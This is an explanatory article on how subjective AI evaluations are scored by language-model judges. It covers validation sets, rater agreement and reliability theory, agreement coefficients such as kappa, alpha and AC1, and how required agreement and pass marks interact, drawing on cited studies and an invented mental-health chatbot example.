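# Agreement requirements and pass marks in machine-scored AI evaluations

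## How subjective AI evaluations are scored by machine

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves. Some evaluations have an answer key, so a program can compare the system's answers to maths problems with the right ones and count the matches. Others have no answer key because they require judgments on which two competent people may differ, such as whether a reply to a frightened person was caring or whether a research proposal is sound. Researchers used to pay people to read and grade such outputs. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do most of this work. A language model used this way is called a *judge*, and the AI system whose outputs it scores is called the *tested model*.

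### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants to know whether it answers distressed users with appropriate care. The company writes messages like those such users send and records the assistant's reply to each. Each message and its reply form an *item*. The company also writes a *rubric*, which sets out the criteria for a good reply. For example, the reply should address what the user said and point to human help when the user may be in danger. Each reply is marked MET if it satisfies the rubric and UNMET otherwise.

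People with clinical training, the *raters*, mark 200 replies using a rubric. The judge marks the same replies using the same rubric, and the company compares the two sets of marks. These replies are the *validation set* because the company uses them to check the judge. If the marks match closely enough, the judge alone marks 1,000 replies from a new model. The *pass mark* is 75%, so if the judge marks at least 750 replies MET, the company concludes that the new model answers distressed users with appropriate care.

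Several steps separate that conclusion from the individual replies, and each can go wrong. The test messages may not resemble real distress. The rubric may leave out something that matters, the raters may disagree about what it means, and the judge may apply it differently from all of them. An average can also hide a few dangerous replies among hundreds of good ones, and 75% may be the wrong pass mark.

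Real evaluations work in much the same way. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations scored a new version of GPT-5 at 92% compliant with the company's guidelines, against 27% for the previous version. VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, is closer to the invented company's evaluation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked VERA-MH's judge on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing the users. Three clinicians, from a pool of six, rated each conversation on five criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The judge then rated the conversations on the same criteria.

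### From school essays to language-model judges

Machine scoring of open-ended writing began with school essays. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page separated the qualities a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, from the features a computer of the time could measure. The program measured 30 such features in 272 essays, including commas, paragraphs, spelling errors and average word length. A statistical regression then weighted these features to predict the grades that four teachers had given. The predictions correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

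Page next tested the method on 138 essays that he had not used to set the weights. He printed the correlations between five graders, four of them human, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and nothing in the table showed which grader was the machine. His standard, that a machine is acceptable if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, is still the usual one. People also still worry that machines count features, such as commas, that accompany good writing but don't make it good. As Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020) recount in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, Page himself raised the case of a shrewd student who supplies whatever the program counts.

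Testing programmes adopted automated essay scoring because human scoring was expensive. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, called the expense and effort of scoring the greatest obstacle to open-ended questions in large tests. In 1999 the GMAT, a business school admission test, became the first large-scale assessment to use automated essay scoring, according to Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005) in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric™ Essay Scoring System*. It used e-rater, a program from the testing organisation ETS. Zhang (2013) reports in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* that by 2012 people taking the GRE, a test for graduate school, were writing more than 1.3 million essays a year. Zhang nonetheless judged the technology too immature to be the only scorer where the stakes were high. The GRE used e-rater to confirm a human rating.

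Language models let machines grade more kinds of text. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, most with no single right answer. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, don't work for a task like that, and human grading is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which answer in each pair was better. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

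Those two figures, which did much to get machine judges accepted, exclude all ties. With ties counted, they fall to 66% and 63%. The lower figures are not as bad as they look, because random choice would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. But the same judge's agreement on the same questions can be reported as 85% or 66%, depending on whether ties are counted.

Many judges today work through a rubric instead of choosing between two answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, is a widely used set of rubrics. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. It checked them against 41,180 criteria describing content that should or should not appear, with a separate request for each criterion. At one minute per criterion, a physician would need about 686 hours, or seventeen working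 weeks.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Agreement* is how often two scorers give the same item the same score, or how close their scores are. Scorers who guess will also match some of the time, so researchers usually report an *agreement coefficient* instead of a raw percentage. The coefficient corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected from chance alone. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with the rating most clinicians chose was 0.81.

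Judges can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had the wrong destination in its instructions. A judge flagged every statement that contradicted the facts, and the share of facts contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents could read each other's messages. Rodrigues at first attributed the rise to one agent's error spreading to the others, but the judge had also flagged statements that pointed out a mistake, such as "the booking says Lisbon, the task says Barcelona". Three new judges from three companies then labelled the same outputs. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, as the first judge had, the new judges agreed with it well (a coefficient of 0.708) and showed a rise of about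 0.20. When he counted only what the agents asserted as their own view, the difference was −0.02, too small to tell from zero. The new labels also come from language models, and human labels to check them are still pending, but the risk that judges will agree on the wrong measure does not depend on the exact figures.

*Reliability* starts from the idea that any score contains some error. The classical theory of tests writes this as

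X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T is the *true score* and E is the error. The true score is what the item would get on average if the same procedure scored it over and over. The error is whatever pushed this particular score off that average, such as a tired rater, an ambiguous line in the rubric or the randomness in a judge's output. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances (the usual measure of spread) add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to real differences between items:

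reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

If the true scores of a batch of essays have a variance of 4 and the scorers' errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the same scorers, with the same error variance, score a batch of more similar essays whose true scores have a variance of only 1, reliability drops to 0.50. Reliability therefore depends on both the scorers and the items, so a figure from one set of items may not hold for another.

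A "true" score in this theory is the score a procedure would keep producing, even if that score is wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable. Those two degrees are part of T in the equation, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal them. Bentley and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and correctness when they ran each of four judges five times over the same conversations. Each judge matched its own earlier ratings at between 0.92 and 0.98, but matched the clinicians' consensus at only 0.77 to 0.82.

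*Validity* is whether scores measure what they are supposed to measure, and a scorer can be entirely consistent and still produce invalid scores. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to submit essays that would fool e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program. One entry repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times. Zhang reports that e-rater gave it the highest possible score and human raters gave it the lowest. A second run would have produced the same score, because e-rater applied its criteria consistently, but those criteria rewarded length in this essay. ETS later fixed this weakness. According to a summary from Cal State LA, human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the trick essays, and e-rater came within a point of the readers on 65%.

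Language-model judges are much harder to fool with repetition, but they can still fail in a subtler way, by missing edits that change the right answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the right answer, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. When the judges were set to be steady under harmless edits, their verdicts correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These judges would have scored well on a test of consistency alone.

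### Two thresholds: required agreement and pass mark

The invented company has to set two numbers. The *required agreement* is the lowest agreement coefficient at which the company will let the judge score alone. The company uses it to assess the judge on the 200 replies that both the raters and the judge have marked. It uses the *pass mark* to assess the tested model on the 1,000 replies that only the judge has marked.

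Meeting an agreement requirement does not show that the tested model would reach a pass mark, or vice versa. Bentley and colleagues required a coefficient of at least 0.70 to call their judge reliable, and it reached 0.81. The same judge gave half of the conversations its worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", on whether the chatbot had checked if the user was suicidal or unsafe. OpenAI's 92%, by contrast, is a score for the tested model. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time but did not report how well its automated scorer agreed with them, so readers cannot tell how much of the 92% reflects the model's performance and how much reflects lenient scoring.

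Whether a system reaches a pass mark depends partly on how lenient the judge is. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early version of that test's judge gave its top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. The judge's ratings would have met a pass mark of 75% "Best Practice", but the clinicians' ratings would not. The developers narrowed the rubric's questions and put them in a fixed order, and *VERA-MH* (2026) lists those changes among the reasons that agreement later rose. Subtracting a fixed amount does not always correct for leniency, because a judge can be lenient on some criteria and strict on others. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a newer judge was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the criteria that many conversations share.

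Even a judge that agrees closely with raters can change a close result. Suppose the company's judge marks 760 of the 1,000 replies MET, which is a pass. Raters would have marked 60 of those UNMET, and would have marked MET another 30 that the judge marked UNMET. The judge agrees with raters on 910 replies, or 91%, but raters would have marked only 730 MET, and the model would have failed.

The company can set the agreement requirement and the pass mark before it sees any results or afterwards. If it waits, it may choose thresholds that the results already meet, such as a requirement of 0.65 after the coefficient comes out at 0.66, or a pass mark of 70% after the new model scores 73%. Researchers face the same choice with their own thresholds. Chen and colleagues preregistered theirs, recording before they saw the results that the people who decided which edits changed the right answer had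 to reach an agreement of at least 0.75. Rodrigues wrote an analysis plan before running the new judges, but chose the margin within which a difference would count as zero only after seeing the result, and said so in the paper. A threshold set in advance can still be a bad one. If the company recorded a pass mark of 75% before anyone had read a reply, the date shows that nobody adjusted it to fit the score, but whether a model that fails one distressed user in four should pass is still an open question.

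## Collecting human ratings and measuring how far people agree

Before the invented company can check its judge, people have to mark the 200 replies in the validation set. Every later figure about the judge depends on those marks, including figures that seem to describe only the judge.

### Building the validation set

The items should resemble the ones the judge will later score alone. If the company takes its 200 replies from an old model that answers in two sentences, it will learn little about how the judge marks a new model that answers in ten. Random sampling keeps the mix realistic but yields few rare cases. If one reply in twenty is dangerous, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten, too few to tell how often the judge misses one. Researchers therefore often *stratify* the sample, dividing the items into groups and drawing a chosen number from each.

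In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. An LLM judge scored all 3,560 interpretations. The researchers picked 60 for human rating, twelve from each model. Half concerned the interviewer's remarks and half the teachers', and the remarks ranged from two words to several hundred. Three raters from a trained pool of four scored each interpretation, with access to the whole transcript. The sample is varied but small. If a judge agrees with raters on 80% of 60 items, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

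Stratifying also changes the overall agreement figure. Suppose the company draws half of its validation set from dangerous replies, and the judge agrees with the raters on 70% of those and 95% of the rest. Overall agreement on this set is 82.5%. In actual use, where one reply in twenty is dangerous, it is about 94%. The company should report the two groups separately, because the overall figure doesn't show that agreement is only 70% on dangerous replies.

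The right raters depend on the claim the company wants to make. Clinicians can tell whether a reply missed a sign of danger, but people who have been in distress may know better whether it felt caring. All raters should work alone, without seeing one another's marks or the judge's. A rater who sees that the judge marked a borderline reply MET may do the same, which raises agreement without making either mark more accurate.

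Before the real scoring, the raters pilot the rubric on a small batch of items and compare their marks, and the company rewrites the lines that they read differently. The company should then exclude the pilot items from the validation set, since the raters have already discussed them. Rubrics often need this rewriting. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a rubric for short stories in which a complexity score of 2 means "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements" and a 3 means some complexity without depth in certain areas. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a story should get a 2 or a 3.

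Zhang and colleagues rewrote such rubrics using examples that people had rated. They had a language model rate each story several times while writing out its reasoning, and kept only the reasoning that reached the same rating as the human raters. Another model used that reasoning to write step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each score. Judges that used the new rubrics agreed more with people and with one another. The researchers did not test whether the longer rubrics also help human raters.

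The company will probably rewrite the judge's prompt several times too, and it needs separate items for that. Suppose it tries twenty prompts on the same 100 replies, and each would agree with raters 80% of the time in the long run. On any 100 replies, chance moves that figure up or down by about four points. If the twenty results vary independently, the best will be around 87%. Results from similar prompts move together, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the company can avoid it altogether by choosing the prompt on one set of replies and measuring agreement on another. Zhang and colleagues did this, testing on stories they had held back.

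### How many raters should score each item

One rater's mark contains error, and averaging several raters' marks cancels some of it. If real differences between replies give the scores a true variance of 2, and the error variance is 3, the reliability of a single rater is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. When three raters score every reply and the company averages their scores, the true variance stays at 2 but the error variance falls to a third, or 1. Reliability rises to 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. With six raters, the error variance is 0.5 and reliability is 2/2.5, or 0.80.

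The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, then

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each extra rater helps less than the one before. Going from one rater to three adds 0.27, but going from three to six adds only 0.13. Reaching 0.90 would take fourteen raters.

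The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent. If all six clinicians trained at the same hospital and learned to overlook the same warning sign, averaging their marks will not reveal the mistake, and the formula will count it as part of the true score. Raters who discuss an item before scoring it also break the assumption, because they pass errors to each other.

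Raters cost money, so the company has to choose between more raters per item and more items. With 600 ratings, it can have three people each score the same 200 replies or one person score 600. Scoring more items gives a steadier estimate of how often the judge agrees with people, while using more raters per item makes each label more trustworthy. The company needs trustworthy labels if it wants to go through the judge's mistakes one at a time.

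Averaging over many items also reduces error. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether language models behave the way they describe themselves. They mostly do not, as the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. To measure behaviour, Contreras put 20 prompts to each of 25 models five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Three judges rated all of them on five traits, such as how guarded or wordy the reply was. A group of 151 people recruited online supplied 906 ratings of 300 of the replies.

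People agreed only weakly on single replies, with an intraclass correlation (an agreement coefficient for numerical ratings) of 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the trait. Contreras then averaged the human ratings for each model, with a median of 37 ratings per model. These averages had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.62 and correlated with the judges' averages at 0.51. The correlation was highest for guardedness (0.63) and lowest for deference (0.25). The overall correlation is imprecise (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66) because it is based on only 25 models.

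Even 37 ratings per model leave a lot of noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of the guardedness ratings from 0.62 to 0.80 would take about 90 ratings per model, and raising the two traits at 0.31 to the same level would take about 330. But a judge too unreliable to trust on a single reply may still put models in roughly the right order. Han and colleagues found that their judge followed the broad trend of human ratings across models but diverged on individual excerpts, and they recommend such judges for weeding out weak models, not for replacing human raters. The invented company could use a judge like that to choose between two models, but not to catch each dangerous reply.

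### How human agreement limits agreement with a judge

When raters disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose two clinicians mark 100 replies and disagree on 25. On each of those 25, the judge can agree with only one clinician. Even if it matches both on the other 75, its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5%.

That limit is well above 75%, the rate at which the clinicians agree with each other. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate, which people often treat as its ceiling, just by making fewer random slips than an individual rater does. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but that was not evidence that its judgment was better than theirs.

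The same thing happens with numerical scores. The correlation between two sets of scores normally can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The table compares another human rater with a perfect judge, which reproduces the true scores without error and so has a reliability of 1. It assumes that a single human rater has a reliability of 0.40.

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their average | Perfect judge's correlation with the average | Another rater's correlation with the average |
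|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

With a panel of three, a judge that correlates with the average rating at 0.60 does better than another human rater would (0.52) but falls well short of a perfect judge (0.82). A company that reports only the comparison with a human rater suggests that the judge needs no further improvement, while reporting only the 0.60 makes the judge look worse than it is, because even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1. In Contreras's study, noise in the human ratings would limit even a perfectly reliable set of judges to a correlation of about 0.66 on average, so the observed 0.51 is about three-quarters of the possible maximum.

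Comparing a rater with the panel average is fair only if the average excludes that rater's own scores. In a panel of three, each person's scores make up a third of the average, which raises their correlation with it. The usual solution is to compare each rater, and the judge, with the average of the other raters. Formal tests for replacing a human rater with a judge build on this comparison.

### Why raters disagree

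Raters disagree because someone was careless, the rubric is vague, or they hold different views. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to find out which one applies.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded raters arguing about their scores. TASTE is a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

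The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement in the transcripts:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
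| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading is the clearest example of careless rating. Giving raters more time and a second look helps, as does repeating items to check whether each rater is consistent. Averaging over more people also helps because careless errors are mostly random. Researchers can also test whether hasty raters affect the conclusions. Contreras repeated the analysis using only raters who typically took at least 30 seconds per reply and reached the same conclusions.

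Adding raters does not fix a vague rubric. If half the clinicians think "points to human help" requires a phone number and half think a general suggestion is enough, the average combines answers to two different questions. The company has to decide which meaning it intended and write it into the rubric.

At least 44% of the disagreements in TASTE were real differences of view, which no rewording would have removed. Researchers who expect a technique to fail will score a proposal built on it lower than researchers who expect it to work, however clear the rubric is. Baig and colleagues suggest giving researchers proposals from their own narrow area, where they know more about what works. When the difference is about values, the company has to either decide whose views the score should represent or report the split.

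For the benchmark itself, Baig and colleagues looked for pairs of proposals on which researchers agreed. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, researchers from outside that discussion agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs.

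Outside researchers agree with the labels on the 92 proposal pairs an estimated 77% of the time. In many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores that may come from different researchers. Using only the 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models are not, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Part of the shortfall arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, even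 though the rubric they were shown told raters not to dwell on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt.

The size of the gap depends on what the 77% means. Commenters on the LessWrong forum, where the team also posted *TASTE*, pointed out that the researchers had discussed their scores and the models had not. One team member agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes of a researcher's time, which is little time to form a considered opinion. The 77% also comes from selected pairs of proposals. On the full set, researchers working alone hardly agreed with one another, so the figure describes the clear cases rather than research judgment in general.

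### What a majority label leaves out

Most evaluations reduce the collected ratings to one label per item, usually the majority's choice or the average. A study of the Thai bar examination illustrates what this can lose. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges score the same 15 essay answers, from five candidates on three questions. One candidate was a language model, though the examiners did not know that. Examiners and judges all worked from the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

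Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three judges the researchers had chosen before collecting any scores. With so few answers, the intervals are wide, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges. On two of the three questions, each group's alpha was 0.75. The gap comes from the remaining question, on which three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules give 0 or 1 for a right answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they do not specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing.

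One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. On the first answer, the examiners' scores of 1, 7 and 8 averaged 5.3, and the three judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Each judge was therefore closer to the examiners' average than any examiner was. But under the rules a score of 5 or 6 means "acceptable" reasoning, and no examiner had given that answer a score in that range.

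Of the wider group of 26 judges, 22 also scored the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. A testing body that picked its judge by agreement with the whole panel would probably adopt the lenient reading, even though nobody had decided that a missing citation should be forgiven. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners practise on a shared batch beforehand, because they wanted to measure the disagreement that practice would have removed. In an ordinary evaluation, a practice batch might have exposed the gap in the rules, and adding one sentence could have fixed it.

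Disputed items can also make a judge look better than it is. When two raters disagree on whether a reply is MET or UNMET, a random label will always match one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, looked for this effect in several sets of human labels. In one set, five people labelled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Over the whole set, agreement was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the judge and the majority label, which suggests that the judge is as good as a person.

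Elangovan and colleagues got different results when they divided the pairs by how far people had agreed. On the 16% with the most disagreement, agreement among people was 0.04 and the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.37. On the 58% where all five people had chosen the same label, the judge's agreement with them was 0.83, and it got 11% of the pairs wrong. Human agreement on those pairs is 1.00 only because the researchers selected them for being unanimous, and a sixth person would have missed some too, so the difference between 1.00 and 0.83 overstates the judge's weakness. The 11% is still useful because it measures errors on items that five people found clear, which the overall figure of 0.72 doesn't show.

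Some items have more than one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that such items affect which judge a validation selects and what researchers then conclude about the tested model. To illustrate both effects, suppose five raters mark each of the invented company's 200 replies. They are unanimous on 100, with 80 MET and 20 UNMET. On each of the other 100, three choose MET and two choose UNMET.

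By majority vote, 180 of the 200 replies are MET, or 90%. Of all the individual marks, 70% are MET. If a single UNMET is enough to fail a reply, only 80 replies are MET, or 40%. With a pass mark of 75%, the model passes under the majority rule and fails under the other two, even though the raters' marks are the same in all three cases. The rule also affects which judge is chosen. A judge that marks all 100 disputed replies MET agrees perfectly with the majority labels. A judge that marks 60 of them MET and 40 UNMET reproduces the raters' overall split, but 40 of its marks count as errors against the majority labels.

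Guerdan and colleagues treat three decisions as connected: how raters give their answers, how researchers combine those answers, and which agreement measure they use. For instance, the company could let raters tick both MET and UNMET when they find both defensible, and then count either answer from the judge as correct. For questions of taste or perception, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of people's, so that a judge scores better if its ratings vary where people's do.

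The case for a single label is practical. A bar candidate has to receive one mark, and a company has to release a model or hold it back. A count of MET replies is much easier to compare with a pass mark than 200 separate distributions. Sometimes the purpose of the evaluation also determines how to combine the ratings. If a missed suicide risk is the worst outcome, majority voting is the wrong rule, and the company has good reason to let one clinician's UNMET outweigh four METs. It can still keep the individual marks and report the judge's agreement separately for unanimous and disputed replies. This requires no further rating and shows readers whether the judge's errors fall on replies that divided the clinicians or on those they agreed on.

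## Choosing and computing an agreement coefficient

The company now has one mark from its raters and one from the judge for each of the 200 replies. A table of the four possible combinations, which statisticians call a confusion matrix, holds everything it needs to compare them:

| | Judge: MET | Judge: UNMET | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: MET | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Raters: UNMET | 16 | 14 | 30 |
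| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The judge agreed with the raters on 174 replies, or 87%, but it accepted 16 of the 30 replies that the raters rejected. Common statistics computed from this table range from 0.44 to 0.92, so the company could describe the judge as mediocre or excellent depending on which statistic it reports.

### Statistics for MET and UNMET marks

In the formulas below, a, b, c and d are the four counts in reading order (160, 10, 16 and 14), and N is their total.

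*Percent agreement* is the share of items that get the same mark from both scorers:

p_o = (a + d) / N = 174/200 = 0.87

*F1* combines two shares. Precision is the share of the judge's MET marks that the raters also gave (160/176, or 0.91), and recall is the share of the raters' MET marks that the judge also gave (160/170, or 0.94). F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure:

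F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 320/346 = 0.92

The formula leaves out d, so the replies that both scorers rejected don't affect it. The company could also compute F1 for UNMET by putting d in place of a, which gives 28/54, or 0.52.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if each scorer kept its share of MET marks but the marks were paired at random. The raters mark 85% of replies MET and the judge marks 88%. With random pairing, both would mark MET on 0.85 × 0.88, or 74.8%, of replies and UNMET on 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8%, so p_e is 0.766. The actual agreement is 0.104 above p_e, out of a possible 0.234, so kappa is 0.104 / 0.234, or 0.44.

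*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.13. D_e is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 400 (346 MET and 54 UNMET) would differ. This is 2 × 346 × 54 / (400 × 399), or 0.234, which makes alpha 0.44. Alpha is close to kappa because the raters and the judge assign MET about equally often. Alpha also works with more than two scorers and with missing ratings, which helps when each clinician in a pool rates only some of the replies.

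Readers should check whose scores went into an alpha. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) computed it from five repeated scores by the same judge, GPT-4o. Alpha was 0.91 with or without the scoring criteria in the prompt, but omitting the criteria lowered the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.59.

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If π is the average of the two scorers' MET shares, here 0.865, then

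p_e = 2π(1 − π) = 0.234

AC1 = (0.87 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234) = 0.83

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Kilem Gwet (2008) assumed that scorers guess on only some items and are certain about the rest. He took an even split of marks as a sign of guessing and estimated the share of items involving a guess as 4π(1 − π), which is 47% for the company. A coin-flip guess agrees with the other mark half the time, which gives the 0.234.

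### Why the same judge passes or fails at 0.80

Suppose the company requires an agreement of 0.80 but doesn't say which statistic it means. The table shows how its judge would fare, alongside a judge that marks every reply MET without reading it.

| Statistic | The company's judge | A judge that always says MET |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for MET | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Percent agreement | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| AC1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
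| F1 for UNMET | 0.52 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.44 | −0.08 |

The company's judge and the useless judge both pass on the first three statistics. The raters marked 85% of the replies MET, so a judge that marks every reply MET will match most of their marks. F1 for MET penalizes such a judge for accepting the 30 bad replies, but the penalty is small because the judge also accepts the 170 good ones. AC1 subtracts very little for chance when nearly all marks are the same. Kappa is 0 for the useless judge because its marks carry no information about which replies the raters rejected.

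An agreement requirement therefore has to specify which statistic it uses. The conventional minimum values mostly come from work on kappa and alpha, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

### The prevalence effect

Chance agreement rises as one mark becomes more common. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate this for two scorers who mark independently of each other. If both mark half the items positive, they will agree on 50% of items, but if both mark 90% positive, they will agree on 82%. That leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and a few disagreements remove much of it.

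In "High agreement but low kappa" (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates this with two examiners who gave 60 eyes a yes or a no. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that the agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77 with the same 88% agreement.

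A more extreme case comes from a study of Japan's national school tests. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, had two people mark language models' answers to open-ended questions. The two agreed 70% of the time on both GPT-5's ten maths answers and GPT-4o's ten, but kappa was 0.00 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-4o.

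Takami and colleagues attribute the zero to the prevalence effect. Their figures also imply that one rater passed all ten of GPT-5's answers and the other passed seven. A rater who passes everything will agree 70% of the time with one who passes 70%, regardless of the answers' content. The zero is therefore accurate in the sense that these marks give no evidence that the two raters recognise the same mistakes, but ten answers are too few to give much evidence either way.

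### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Gwet considers it a defect. In his example, two raters classify 125 people. Both say "positive" for 118, and they disagree on the other 7. They agree 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet thinks such raters should count as highly reliable, and their AC1 would be 0.94. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes a related criticism. Raters may mark most cases positive because they correctly see that most cases are positive, but that expertise does not raise their kappa.

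Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 goes wrong in the other direction. They point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent scorers with the same positive share *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 rises as the marks become more lopsided, even though agreement is then easier to reach by chance. If two raters each mark 90% of items positive, they must agree on at least 80% of items. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke describe the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

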